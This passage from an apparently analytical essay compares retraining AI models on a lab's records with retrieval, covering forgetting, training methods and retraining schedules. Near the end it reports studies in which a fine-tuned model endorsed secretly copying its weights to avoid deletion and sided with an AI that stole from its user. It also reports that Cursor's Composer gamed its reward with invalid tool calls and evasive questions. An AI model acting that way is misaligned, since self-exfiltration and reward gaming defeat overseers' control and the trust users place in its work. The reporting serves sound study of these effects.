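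Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, also leave the model's weights unchanged. They build some sequences so that the solution to an early task is a usable part of a later one, and compare these with ordinary sequences where nothing guarantees a connection. They measure transfer gain, the improvement that earlier tasks bring to later ones. Wizwand, a site that tracks benchmarks, lists the coding scores in its table *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*. With connected tasks, the researchers' own memory system, MemProbe, got 66.7 per cent right. ReAct, a standard agent design without memory, got 44.8 per cent on both kinds of sequence, as expected. The difference of about 22 points is large, but the researchers arranged the connected tasks so that memory would help.

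Memory can also hurt an agent's performance where there is no such arrangement. In a simulated science laboratory with an ordinary sequence of tasks, ReAct, an agent without memory, scored 64.4 per cent, according to Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream*. The memory system MemProbe scored 66.7, but two other memory systems scored only about 59.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to AI research. Five agents worked through series of small machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or electricity use, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, and another started fresh each time. The copies with experience reached a working solution sooner, which put them ahead by an average of 24.0 points out of 100 after a quarter of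 the time, but their lead was only 1.2 points at the deadline. Experience clearly improved the final results of only the Sonnet 4.6 agent. The two strongest agents, which used Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, did slightly worse with experience.

Qin and colleagues then isolated the effect of notes. Every agent started in a fresh session and received cards summarising earlier experiments on related problems, cards from unrelated problems, or no cards. Related cards improved the first attempt more than unrelated ones for three of the four models tested, but the same three were then slower to find good solutions. The cards mostly had little effect on final results. In one case, a very specific card kept Sonnet working on a weaker type of forecasting model.

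The problems were short, and most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. Reaching a good setting early is worth much more on a training run that costs millions than in a 30-minute exercise. But if an agent can have the right lesson in front of it and still not get a better result, putting that lesson into the weights may not help either. And if the lesson is wrong, the lab can delete a note far more easily than it can undo the training.

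### Costs, corrections and things nobody looks up

Even where two methods give equally good answers, they differ in ways that matter to a lab.

| | Knowledge in the weights | Documents, notes or long context |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per query | Nothing extra to read, after a large cost up front | The model pays to read the added text every time |
| Speed of update | The next training round | Minutes |
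| Correcting or deleting | More training, with an uncertain result | Edit or delete the text, then find whatever repeats it |
| Tracing to a source | No built-in way | The agent can point to the document |
| Knowledge the model would not think to look up | Can influence its first guess, though not reliably | Available only if it is already in the context |

Wang and colleagues measured the first two differences. Building a keyword index took two minutes, while fine-tuning took between 3.5 and 41 hours on eight GPUs, the chips that train and run such models. But retrieval, unlike fine-tuning, slowed the model down. Adding five retrieved snippets made each query about ten times longer, which cut the speed at which the model processed text by 78 per cent.

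Whether training saves money depends on how much the agents read and how much text the lab trains on. Suppose a lab's agents start 10,000 sessions a day and each reads 50,000 tokens of background, or 45 billion tokens in total over three months. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so the same computation would cover training on about 15 billion tokens. That is far less than Google's trillion-token mixture, but several times more than the 1.75 billion tokens that ten thousand rewritten experiment records would produce. The estimate leaves out the memory that a long context occupies, which raises the cost of reading, and the savings from processing shared background only once, which lower it. On these numbers, a small, well-chosen set of records could recover its training cost within three months, while a corpus of Google's size would need another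 justification.

The clearest advantage of documents is that they are easier to correct, though this advantage is smaller than it looks. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an outside store only moves the difficulty of adding new knowledge without disturbing the old. If agents save notes freely, the store fills with duplicates and contradictions, and old entries compete with new ones in every search. An engineer may delete the note about the old data-loader workaround but leave six others written as if the fault still exists.

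Current memory systems handle such knock-on effects badly. *MEME*, a benchmark for agents' memory, has two kinds of question that require reasoning about how remembered facts depend on one another. Six systems averaged 2.9 and 1.4 per cent on these questions, although the systems were adequate at finding facts that hadn't changed. An agent using Claude Opus 4.7 and ordinary files did better, but at about 70 times the basic cost. Retraining doesn't obviously solve the problem, because a model that had learned seven records about the fault would need to unlearn all of them.

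The last row of the table gives the best argument for training, but none of these studies tests it properly. The completion models got their snippets automatically, and the agents in the benchmarks knew that their earlier work might be relevant. A lab would want to know whether an agent that sees a sudden drop in error suspects the data loader before anybody mentions it. Putting the right note into every session would achieve the same thing, if the lab has few enough notes to fit.

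### Training in what lasts and retrieving the rest

A lab can combine retraining with retrieval. Wang and colleagues gave retrieved snippets to their fine-tuned models and raised the share of exactly right lines to 57 per cent, from 54 with keyword retrieval alone. Training added more with weaker search methods such as UniXcoder, where it raised the score from 42 to 52 per cent. So a trained model depends less on finding the perfect document. This should matter more for arguments in old chats than for code, because people rarely describe a problem in the same words twice.

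The natural way to divide knowledge between training and retrieval is by how quickly it goes out of date. Lorica recommends retrieval for information that changes or is too large to train into the model, and continued pretraining for specialised knowledge and ways of working that public data barely covers. In a lab, the knowledge to train in would include the layout of the codebase, the purpose of internal tools, and the faults that keep recurring on its clusters. The current launch script, yesterday's results and the list of chips under repair belong in documents.

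The retraining schedule determines which facts a lab can rely on the model's weights for. If a lab retrains every three months and needs a month to prepare each new version, the newest records in the weights are between one and four months old while the model is in use. A setting that changes every six weeks would be wrong for most of that time, although a naming convention that has lasted five years would be safe to leave to the weights.

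Training can also make a model better at searching. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters trains its model to use the company's own search and research systems. A lab could similarly train an agent on records of successful investigations, so that it learns to check the data loader's incident log when loss drops after a restart. The agent would suspect the data loader because of its training and get the current facts from the log, so it wouldn't miss a note about the data loader by searching for "loss drop".

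The weights and the current documentation will sometimes conflict. For example, the model may have learned a workaround that the lab dropped last month and now documents as something not to use. Agents in Continual Learning Bench held on to outdated beliefs even after a plain warning, so a lab can't assume that the model will follow the newer document. The lab could include such conflicts in the training data, with dated records and examples in which the right action is to follow the later one. It would also have to test for them after every round of training, because the facts most likely to cause trouble are the ones that changed since the previous one.

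## Whether new training erases old abilities or changes behaviour

When an agent reads a document, its weights don't change, so it keeps its other abilities. Training on the document changes the weights, and those that store the document's facts may also be ones the model uses for arithmetic or for following instructions. Google's first attempt at customising a model cut its score by half on one coding test and by nine-tenths on another. Its second attempt did much better, and researchers have since found several ways to limit the damage, though they have tried most of them only on small models.

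### Why a model forgets

In each training step, a program works out how the error on the current text would change if each weight were slightly larger. This list of slopes is called the gradient. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the error on the new text

Here η is the learning rate. The formula has no term for the old abilities. If a weight also matters for solving equations, the step changes it anyway, and nothing in the training measures whether the model has become worse at equations. Over thousands of steps, the small losses in ability add up. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* traces this inside models fine-tuned for reasoning, where training repurposed some of the model's existing internal features and suppressed others that only the original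 model had used.

Replay puts the old text back into the formula. If a share r of the training data is old text, the training minimises a mixed error:

L(θ) = (1 − r) × L_new(θ) + r × L_old(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights. A toy model with a single weight w shows the effect. Suppose the error on old text is w², which is lowest at 0, and the error on new text is (w − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Training on new text alone moves w from 0 to 1, and the old error rises from 0 to 1. If a third of the data is replay, the mixed error is lowest at w = 2/3, where the old error is 0.44 and the new error 0.11. So replay more than halves the damage, and the model learns the new text slightly less well. A real model has billions of weights and can usually find a setting that suits both kinds of text better than this.

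### What Google's model lost

Kini and colleagues report three tests of general ability, scored by the percentage of problems the model solved at the first attempt.

| Model | Data science | Code from a written description | Competitive coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gemini | 45.8 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| Continued pretraining from the finished base model | 11.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Replay and an earlier starting point | 39.0 | 70.3 | 12.0 |

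A model trained on Google's internal data was good at maintaining Google's old code, but it had largely lost the ability to write a new program for an unfamiliar problem. Kini and colleagues attribute the loss to the difference between Google's internal data and ordinary web text. Replay, which mixes earlier training data into the new training, and the use of an earlier checkpoint together recovered between 70 and 89 per cent of the lost points.

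The paper doesn't separate the effects of the two changes or give the share of replay, so another lab can't tell which to copy first. The earlier start probably helps because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the weights settle. Training a settled model on a trillion new tokens means raising the rate again and disturbing the weights.

The repaired model still trails ordinary Gemini on all three tests, by more than a quarter in competitive coding. The gap evidently didn't bother Google's developers, who kept more of the repaired model's code. It could matter more in research, because an agent that analyses experiments does a lot of data science, and a lab wouldn't want training on past analyses to make the agent worse at new ones.

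Google's training also ran into a problem with the model's design. Gemini is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers contain separate sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Each expert has room for a limited number of tokens at a time. If an expert has room for 125 tokens and the router sends it 400, the layer skips the other 275. Developers normally prevent this with a rule that spreads tokens across the experts, but Google's internal data was so uniform that the rule failed and the router kept sending tokens to the same experts. Scores stopped improving about 45 per cent of the way through the run, and the team had to change the routing. A lab's records could easily cause the same problem, since thousands of experiment configurations differ by only a few numbers.

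The other failure came from the invented steps that Google added to old code changes to improve the model's reasoning. After post-training, the model was worse at calling tools. Kini and colleagues think the wordy style of the examples interfered with the exact format that tools require. They had similar trouble when they put internal data into their own formats, and it eased when they used formats already familiar to Gemini from pretraining. A lab's agents call tools for most of their work, so even a small loss of this kind would do a lot of harm. Logs of earlier agent sessions, the obvious source of new training data, are also full of tool calls in whatever format the lab was using at the time.

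### Gentler training at Thomson Reuters

Training with LoRA can weaken a model's existing abilities even though it leaves the original weights unchanged, because the added weights change what the model writes. Thomson Reuters began with LoRA, and according to Lorica, its early models got better at the tasks the company trained them for while other abilities deteriorated.

The company's researchers later tested LoRA more carefully in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues), comparing it with two other gentle methods, a lower learning rate and a shorter training run. All three reduced forgetting, but they reduced the learning of legal material about as much. After post-training, none of these models was better at law or at general tasks than a model that had skipped the extra pretraining. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), however, found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that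 a lower learning rate can greatly reduce the loss of general ability from fine-tuning on a specialised field. The results may differ because fine-tuning on a set of medical questions involves much less new material than training on 200 billion tokens of legal and regulatory text.

What worked for Chen and colleagues was to train hard and then go part of the way back. They trained all the weights on the new data and averaged the result with the model from before that training:

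merged weights = α × weights after + (1 − α) × weights before

With α at 0.3, the merge keeps 30% of the change from training, so a weight that training had moved from 0.50 to 0.80 ends up at 0.59. The experiments covered a tenfold range of learning rates, between 20 and 200 billion tokens, and many values of α. Strong training followed by a merge that kept only a modest share of the change beat the gentler methods on both legal and general tests. The training data was about one-third company documents, one-third rewritten versions of them, and one-third replay. In trials on smaller models, replacing a public replay set with a better-selected one raised coding scores by an average of 5.4 percentage points.

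The finished Thomson model improved on most general tests, and its score for following instructions rose from 85.6 to 91.4. This is encouraging because *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) cites research which found that following instructions is the main ability models lose in specialised fine-tuning. Its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, but most of that drop seems to have come before the legal training. Thomson was built from a version of the open model Qwen that researchers had adjusted to be more politically neutral, and that version already scored only 40.9. Changing a model's values can therefore reduce its abilities too, although a three-point difference on a set of coding tests may partly be noise.

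Kardos-Nyheim concludes that no existing method fully solves forgetting. Chen and colleagues say that forgetting in large models is now usually a slow loss of particular abilities, which is hard to notice. Google's middle row shows that it can still be sudden.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Two ways of teaching a model the same skill can damage its older abilities to very different degrees. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, taught a small Qwen model mathematics, chemistry and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on older benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was largest for mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task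 came with a large loss on the older benchmarks.

They explain this by how far the training moves the model's answers on the new task. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a question x, with π₀ as the original model and π as the trained one, it adds up over all possible answers y:

KL = Σ π₀(y | x) × log( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) )

Suppose a question has two correct wordings, and the original model uses each half the time. If training changes the split to 60/40, the divergence from the original model is 0.02. If the split becomes 90/10, the divergence is 0.51, about 25 times as much, although the answers are no more correct. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model imitate whatever wording the examples use. Reinforcement learning works from the model's own answers, so it tends to end at the good solution closest to the original model.

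Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested what predicts forgetting by training a small network to recognise both digits and clothing. They then retrained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, so any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit. KL divergence from the original model, measured on the digits, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the size of the weight change accounted for at most 58 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent. When the researchers gave the small network supervised training on labels calculated to keep it as close as possible to the original, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original model, and a lab can measure this closeness during training without testing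 every old ability.

Facts are harder to teach with reinforcement learning, because it can strengthen only answers that the model already gives occasionally, and no model will guess that run 412 reached its full learning rate after 500 steps. Self-distillation avoids this problem by giving one copy of the model the fact in its context. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the copy without the fact writes its own answer, and training moves that answer, token by token, towards what the informed copy would have written. The informed copy also stays closer to the original model than an ordinary fine-tuned model does, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26 in one test.

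A seven-billion-parameter model was trained in turn on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With self-distillation, it learned each skill and kept the previous ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill began to fade as soon as training on the next one started. In a test on recent events, 89 per cent of answers were fully right after self-distillation, compared with 80 per cent after fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9 per cent after continued pretraining on articles about the events.

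Another of their results is directly relevant to lab records, which often give a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. They trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions whose example answers contained no reasoning. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to skip its reasoning, so its accuracy fell from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and its answers became about 30 per cent shorter. Self-distillation instead raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent and preserved most of the answers' length.

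The method needs about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long, and some forgetting remains. It also works badly with weak models, which learn too little from what they read. At three billion parameters it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, at seven billion it did four points better, and at 14 billion seven points better. If that trend continues, the method should work well on a lab's own large models. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a related method for coding, in which the informed copy sees feedback such as error messages, which labs have in abundance. That method also caused less forgetting than fine-tuning on the informed copy's answers.

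### Changing only a few weights

Another approach is to store new knowledge in a dedicated part of the model. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one layer of a small model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a tiny fraction. Training on a new fact changes only the few hundred slots that matter most to that fact.

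To choose the slots, they borrowed a formula from document search. A slot's score is its share of all the uses in the new text, multiplied by

log( (B + 1) / (b + 1) )

where B is the number of samples of ordinary text and b is the number of those samples that use the slot. They took 1,000 samples. A slot that appears in all of them, perhaps because it helps with grammar, gets log(1) = 0, so training never touches it. A slot that appears in only nine gets about 4.6 and is a good place for something new.

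The researchers then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and tested it on a different set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, by 71 per cent with LoRA, and by 11 per cent with the sparse method, which taught the new facts at least as well. The test put the other two methods at a disadvantage, because teaching one isolated fact at a time is one of the worst ways to train a model. When the researchers used Wikipedia paragraphs, rewritten in many ways, the model learned much better with ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA but still forgot more than with the sparse method.

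The model had only 1.3 billion parameters and had the memory from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have finished pretraining, which is closer to a lab's situation. It also found little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning severely damaged the model's ability to solve school mathematics problems. Neither experiment shows how many years of records a memory could hold before new facts begin to overwrite old ones.

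### Stacking updates or starting again

All of these methods leave some damage after one round, and a retraining loop has many rounds. The lab can stack its updates, training each version from the previous one on only the newest records, or it can restart each time from a clean base model and train on all the records so far.

Stacking is cheaper, but the damage builds up. If a model loses 2 per cent of some ability in each round, it has about 78 per cent (0.98¹²) left after twelve quarterly rounds. Replay slows the loss, but the lab then has to replay its own records from earlier rounds as well as general text. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues object to replay because the amount of material to replay grows as a model gains experience. A modern model has also been through several stages of training, and the lab would have to protect what it gained from each.

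Restarting avoids the build-up because each version has been through only one round of new training. It also makes corrections easier. If the lab has fixed the data loader, for example, it can delete the records of the old workaround before the next restart, and the new model won't learn it.

Restarting each quarter means training on the same records again and again. If every quarter adds the same amount of text, twelve stacked rounds process twelve quarters' worth, while twelve restarts process 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78. For a small, well-chosen set, this is still not much text. At 1.75 billion tokens a quarter, the earlier estimate for ten thousand rewritten experiment records, all twelve restarts together process about 137 billion tokens, not counting replay, which is less than a seventh of Google's single mixture. At a trillion tokens a quarter, they would process 78 trillion, and the lab would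 have to consider more carefully whether to restart. Restarting from an early checkpoint, as Google did, also means repeating the end of pretraining every time.

Companies that customise other people's models have mostly started again from a new base model, because better ones kept appearing. Kardos-Nyheim writes that Thomson Reuters changed its base model many times, and Lorica writes that C3 AI has repeated its process over five generations of open models. Chen and colleagues expect to build more on their own earlier checkpoints, but they have not yet shown how several such generations affect a model. A lab that releases a new base model every few months has to restart at each release anyway. Between releases, it could add small updates one on top of another, so that no version has more than two or three.

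There is little evidence on long series of updates. The trivia test involved a thousand updates in a row, one per fact, but both the updates and the model were tiny. The self-distillation test involved three updates. Neither resembles training a large model on billions of tokens every quarter for three years, so a lab that stacked each update on the last would largely be relying on its own tests.

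### Changes nobody intended

A model that has forgotten an ability scores lower on tasks it used to do well. Training can also change how a model reasons or what it tends to do, and a lab may not have a test for those changes.

Some apparent forgetting may be a change in reasoning style. In *Why Does Off-Model SFT Degrade Capabilities?*, SebastianP and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on another model's answers to ordinary chat requests. The trained models did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, but some became much worse at mathematics that requires long reasoning. This happened even when the other model was stronger, as when Qwen models imitated Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The researchers tentatively conclude that the models had learned an unfamiliar style of reasoning and used it badly.

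Several of their tests support this. A small amount of further training on the model's own earlier answers, on unrelated subjects, usually restored most of its mathematical ability. Training on lists of numbers from the other model did much less harm, presumably because they have no reasoning style. When the researchers labelled the examples so that the model imitated the other one only in "mode B", its mathematics got worse only in that mode. The damage isn't always this shallow, since one large Llama model remained partly confused after all its weights were trained.

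This fits the results on self-distillation, where a model also does best with material in its own words. It suggests that a lab should have the model rewrite records written by people or by other companies' models, and mix in some of the model's ordinary answers. The growing share of records written by earlier versions of the same model may also help, despite the mistakes in them.

Training on a new fact can also make a model bring it up in unrelated contexts. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* calls this priming and studies it with 1,320 short texts. The probability that the model gives a text's key words before training predicts how strongly the text affects unrelated answers afterwards. A lab could therefore check its records in advance and add context to the riskiest ones. Otherwise, a model trained on the records of run 412 might bring up warm-up in an unrelated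 discussion.

Experiment records contain many conclusions that were later overturned, and training on these may do harm beyond teaching the individual mistakes. *What happens when you train models on false facts* found that training on false facts made true and false statements harder to tell apart in the model's internal activity than training on neutral information did. The experiment used deliberate falsehoods, whereas a lab's archive is mostly true, so the effect would probably be weaker there. The finding is still a reason to mark overturned results clearly before training on them.

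*Learning New Facts Can Change LLM Behavior* (Juggins, 2026) tested whether training a model on fictional facts about AI changes its answers. Juggins invented a research consortium that announces in 2027 that eleven leading AI models count as moral persons. Another model wrote 6,903 documents set in a world where this had happened, and Juggins fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on them. In questions about an AI that had stolen money from its user, the share of answers that sided with the AI rose from almost nothing to 38 per cent. Describing the announcement in the prompt had a larger effect, so the risk isn't limited to training. Unlike a prompt, though, retraining would make the belief persist beyond the session and in every copy of the model.

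Juggins then had another AI model question the trained one in seven scenarios, with about five conversations each. In an interview about the welfare of AI models, the trained model called itself a moral person, although the invented announcement didn't cover it. In one conversation it also endorsed secretly copying its own weights to another server to avoid deletion. In another scenario it began to invent tool calls, apparently for reasons unrelated to the new belief. In the other five, including a shutdown notice and a chance to blackmail an executive, it behaved much like the original model. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found a similar pattern with political opinions, which had less influence on questions further from the training data but still affected some practical tasks.

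This is one small study of one invented fact, with no ordinary text mixed into the training. It is still relevant to an AI lab, because the lab's internal discussions are full of statements about its own models, including when it will retire them, how it tests them for deception, and whether they have interests. A model trained on those discussions would learn these statements as facts about itself. The lab could easily miss the effect, since a test based only on Juggins's shutdown and blackmail scenarios would have shown almost no effect.

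## How often a lab could retrain, test and deploy a model

A lab can repeat the retraining loop only as fast as it can complete every stage, and the training run is often the shortest stage.

### The training run

Developers usually estimate the computation for training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, where a parameter is one of the model's weights. To predict a token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For N parameters and D tokens,

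operations = 6 × N × D

In a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the active parameters, which are those used to process each token. Kimi K2.5, Cursor's starting model, has roughly one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active.

Suppose a lab has a model with 100 billion active parameters and 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 4 × 10¹⁸ together. These are round numbers for illustration. Training takes about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a trillion tokens, the size of Google's corpus, takes 6 × 10²³ operations. The chips can do that in 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours. A weekly batch of 10 billion tokens takes 25 minutes, or 50 minutes with an equal amount of replay.

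Writing the training text needn't take long either. Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model from November 2026, produces about 110 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that speed, one copy would need half a year to write the 1.75 billion tokens estimated earlier for ten thousand experiment records, but ten thousand copies working in parallel would finish in under half an hour.

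The conclusion holds for much larger models. A model with a trillion active parameters would take about four hours to train on the weekly batch, using the same chips. Raw training time becomes a constraint only when a lab restarts from a clean base model every quarter and has records as large as Google's. The twelfth restart would cover 12 trillion tokens and take the cluster three weeks, even with the smaller model.

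### Preparation and post-training

Preparing data takes the most work the first time. Ebrahimi and colleagues needed a twelve-step pipeline for their refactoring examples, and about a fifth of the 5,704 tasks it generated produced nothing usable. Rerunning such a pipeline takes much less effort, but the lab's archive keeps changing as teams adopt new tools and log formats, and somebody has to mark the results that later experiments overturned.

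Post-training is harder to speed up. At the company Ebrahimi and colleagues describe, post-training combines data for many skills into one mixture, and the teams responsible for those skills compete for limited data and computing power. The company therefore does full post-training runs on a schedule. Between runs, teams build candidate datasets and test them by fine-tuning an existing checkpoint. Before proposing a dataset for the next run, they check whether it improves the intended skill, whether it damages others, and whether the improvement remains when the agent tools change.

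Yann Dubois, who co-leads the team that assembles OpenAI's final post-training runs, describes a similar arrangement in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. Separate teams work on different skills, and his team decides what goes into the run. Perhaps half the teams get their improvements into a given release, and the rest wait for the next one. Trying out a change takes days in the last stages of training and can take months in the earlier ones.

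On a schedule like this, a dataset of lab records finished one day late can wait a whole cycle. A team that has just documented the data-loader fault would have to get that record approved alongside everyone else's improvements to mathematics, writing and tool use. But teams can do much of the slow work before the run starts, and a quick fine-tuning trial would show them whether a model learns anything from the examples.

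Reinforcement learning adds a delay that more chips can't remove, because the model has to finish a task before anyone can score the attempt and training can adjust the weights for the next one. Artificial Analysis measured about 21 minutes per task for Neon on its tests. At that length, a thousand consecutive updates would take about 15 days. If each task were an eight-hour experiment, the same number of updates would take eleven months.

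Cursor reduces this delay by letting some machines produce attempts while others train. New weights can reach an agent mid-task, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest attempt. However, part of each attempt then comes from an older version of the model, and the longer the task, the more the versions differ. A lab that wants to train on real research tasks would have to accept large differences between versions or use shorter tasks.

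### Testing and release

A lab has to check every version for forgotten abilities and unwanted changes in behaviour. Cursor does part of this automatically by running its test suites on each new checkpoint, but open-ended work is harder to score. Dubois calls evaluation a bottleneck. A request for a website has many good answers, and in some fields few people can still judge the model's work.

Tests also become less useful over time. Dubois points out that anything that can score a model can also produce training data, so models soon become very good at whatever the test measures. In a retraining loop, this would happen even if nobody intended it, because the records of each round include the problems used to test the previous one. Cursor keeps replacing its tests with newer tasks from its engineers' sessions. A lab could do the same with problems that came up after the training data's cut-off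 date, though somebody would have to prepare them for each round.

Releasing the model to a few users first can reveal faults that no test covers. Kini and colleagues ran their comparison with 29,000 developers for seven working days, which gave them 203,000 developer-days of data. A statistical check showed that this was enough to detect differences in most of their main measures. A lab with 1,000 researchers would need about ten months to collect as much.

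The estimate below compares making a small update to a finished model with running a full round from an earlier checkpoint. The training times come from the calculation above, and the release time for a full round comes from Google's test. The other figures are guesses for a well-organised lab that already has a data pipeline.

| Stage | Small weekly update | Full round |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the records | 1–2 days | 14–28 days |
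| Choosing the mixture on smaller models | Reuse the old one | 7 days |
| Training on the records | Under an hour | 2 days |
| Post-training | Skip it | 14–28 days |
| Testing for lost abilities | 1 day | 7 days |
| Safety evaluation | 1 day | 7–14 days |
| Staged release | 1–2 days | 10 days |
| Total | 4–6 days | 61–96 days |

Training on the records takes 2 or 3 per cent of the time in a full round. Preparation and post-training are the slowest stages, but a lab can prepare the next round's records while the current round is running, so the delay from post-training is harder to avoid. By overlapping rounds, the lab could release a version every month, although each version's newest records would still be two or three months old.

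The weekly update is fast mainly because it skips post-training. The lab would train the finished assistant directly, using a method less likely to damage it, such as self-distillation. If the update still damaged the assistant, the lab would have to run a full round of post-training to repair it properly, or discard that week's update.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor retrains its models far more often than this. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit as they type and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and collect the user reactions it needs for the next training step.

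The model learns both what to suggest and when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns 0. If the user will accept with probability p, the expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so showing the suggestion pays off only when p is above 25 per cent. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28 per cent more of those they saw. For the same amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions would hardly change (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users got about as much help with fewer interruptions.

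Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer tasks and takes longer to update. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In that time it collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, runs its tests and deploys the result if nothing important got worse. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

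Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor originally threw out examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward. A research agent scored on how many of its experiments succeed could similarly learn to propose only safe ones, and a lab might take much longer to notice.

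Cursor's loop is good evidence that a company can train, test and deploy a large model several times a day. It is much weaker evidence that hourly retraining could serve as a memory, because Composer learns from users' reactions. These teach it how to behave, such as when to edit and when to ask, but can't teach it new facts such as the settings of run 412.

### Why research results are slower to learn from

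Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. The reaction is also fairly easy to interpret, because a rejected edit is a short piece of text that the model has just written. After a month-long experiment, the lab might have one disappointing score and several million tokens of planning, code and analysis. Dubois describes the same problem in long agent tasks generally. The result comes only at the end, so it provides very little information per token, and it is hard to work out which decisions were good.

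A lab also finishes far fewer experiments than Cursor gets requests. To tell whether an update raised the share of successful experiments from 50 to 52 per cent, a lab needs about 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² = 10,000 results from each version, by a standard statistical rule. At 500 experiments a month, collecting all 20,000 would take more than three years. Cursor's suggestion model gets 20,000 requests in about five seconds, although it doesn't show a suggestion for every one.

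Learning from old results is also a problem, because both of Cursor's methods work best when the data comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data makes learning harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. If a lab updated its model every five hours, it would go through 144 versions during a 30-day experiment, and the result would show how well version 1 had planned the experiment.

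Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become clearer as agents work for several hours at a time, because users will judge a complete piece of work. Similarly, a finished experiment is better evidence of whether a plan was good than a colleague's first reaction to it. The lab could also use quick signals during the experiment, such as whether the code ran and whether a reviewer found a mistake in the analysis. These would make the agent more careful but do little to improve its choice of experiments.

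### What each interval could carry

An update's usefulness depends on how much of a project is over before the model learns about a finding. With regular updates, the average delay is half the interval between cut-off dates plus the time needed to prepare and release the new version. The table applies this to a finding made on the first day of a 12-week project, based on the middle of the estimates above. It uses ten months as the length of a model generation, roughly the time between Gemini 3 Pro and the first Gemini 4 model.

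| Interval | What an update could carry | Average wait | Project over by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hours | Habits and preferences from users' reactions | A few hours | Under 1% |
| A week | Recent faults, settings and results, rewritten in many ways | 8–9 days | 10% |
| Three months | The whole archive, new kinds of exercise, repeated post-training | About 4 months | All of it |
| A model generation | The same, with better general abilities | 7–8 months | All of it, and nearly two more projects |

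The second team in the data-loader example ran into the fault two weeks after the first team did. A weekly update would have reached the second team's agent in time, even if the first team had found the fault just after a cut-off date, but a quarterly update would have arrived months too late. Even if the lab shortened a full round to 30 days, the average wait for a quarterly update would be about 75 days, or nine-tenths of the project's length.

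Weekly updates could therefore help during a project, but the lab would have to judge each one on little evidence. If it ran 50 tests every week, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a loss, at least one would do so in 92 per cent of weeks. The lab could ignore small losses, but a real loss of 0.2 per cent a week would then go unnoticed and add up to about 10 per cent in a year.

Training takes so little compute that the lab could go back to the last quarterly version each week and train it on everything recorded since. No model would then have more than one small update on top of a full round. By the thirteenth week, the lab would be training on 130 billion tokens, which the illustrative cluster could process in about five and a half hours. Comparing each week's model with the quarterly version, as well as with the previous week's, would make a slow decline easier to see.

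A lab would still need quarterly rounds for changes that a small update can't make, such as removing outdated records or adding new kinds of exercise. Quarterly rounds would also suit knowledge that stays useful for years, because a four-month delay matters less for it.

### When a newer base model arrives

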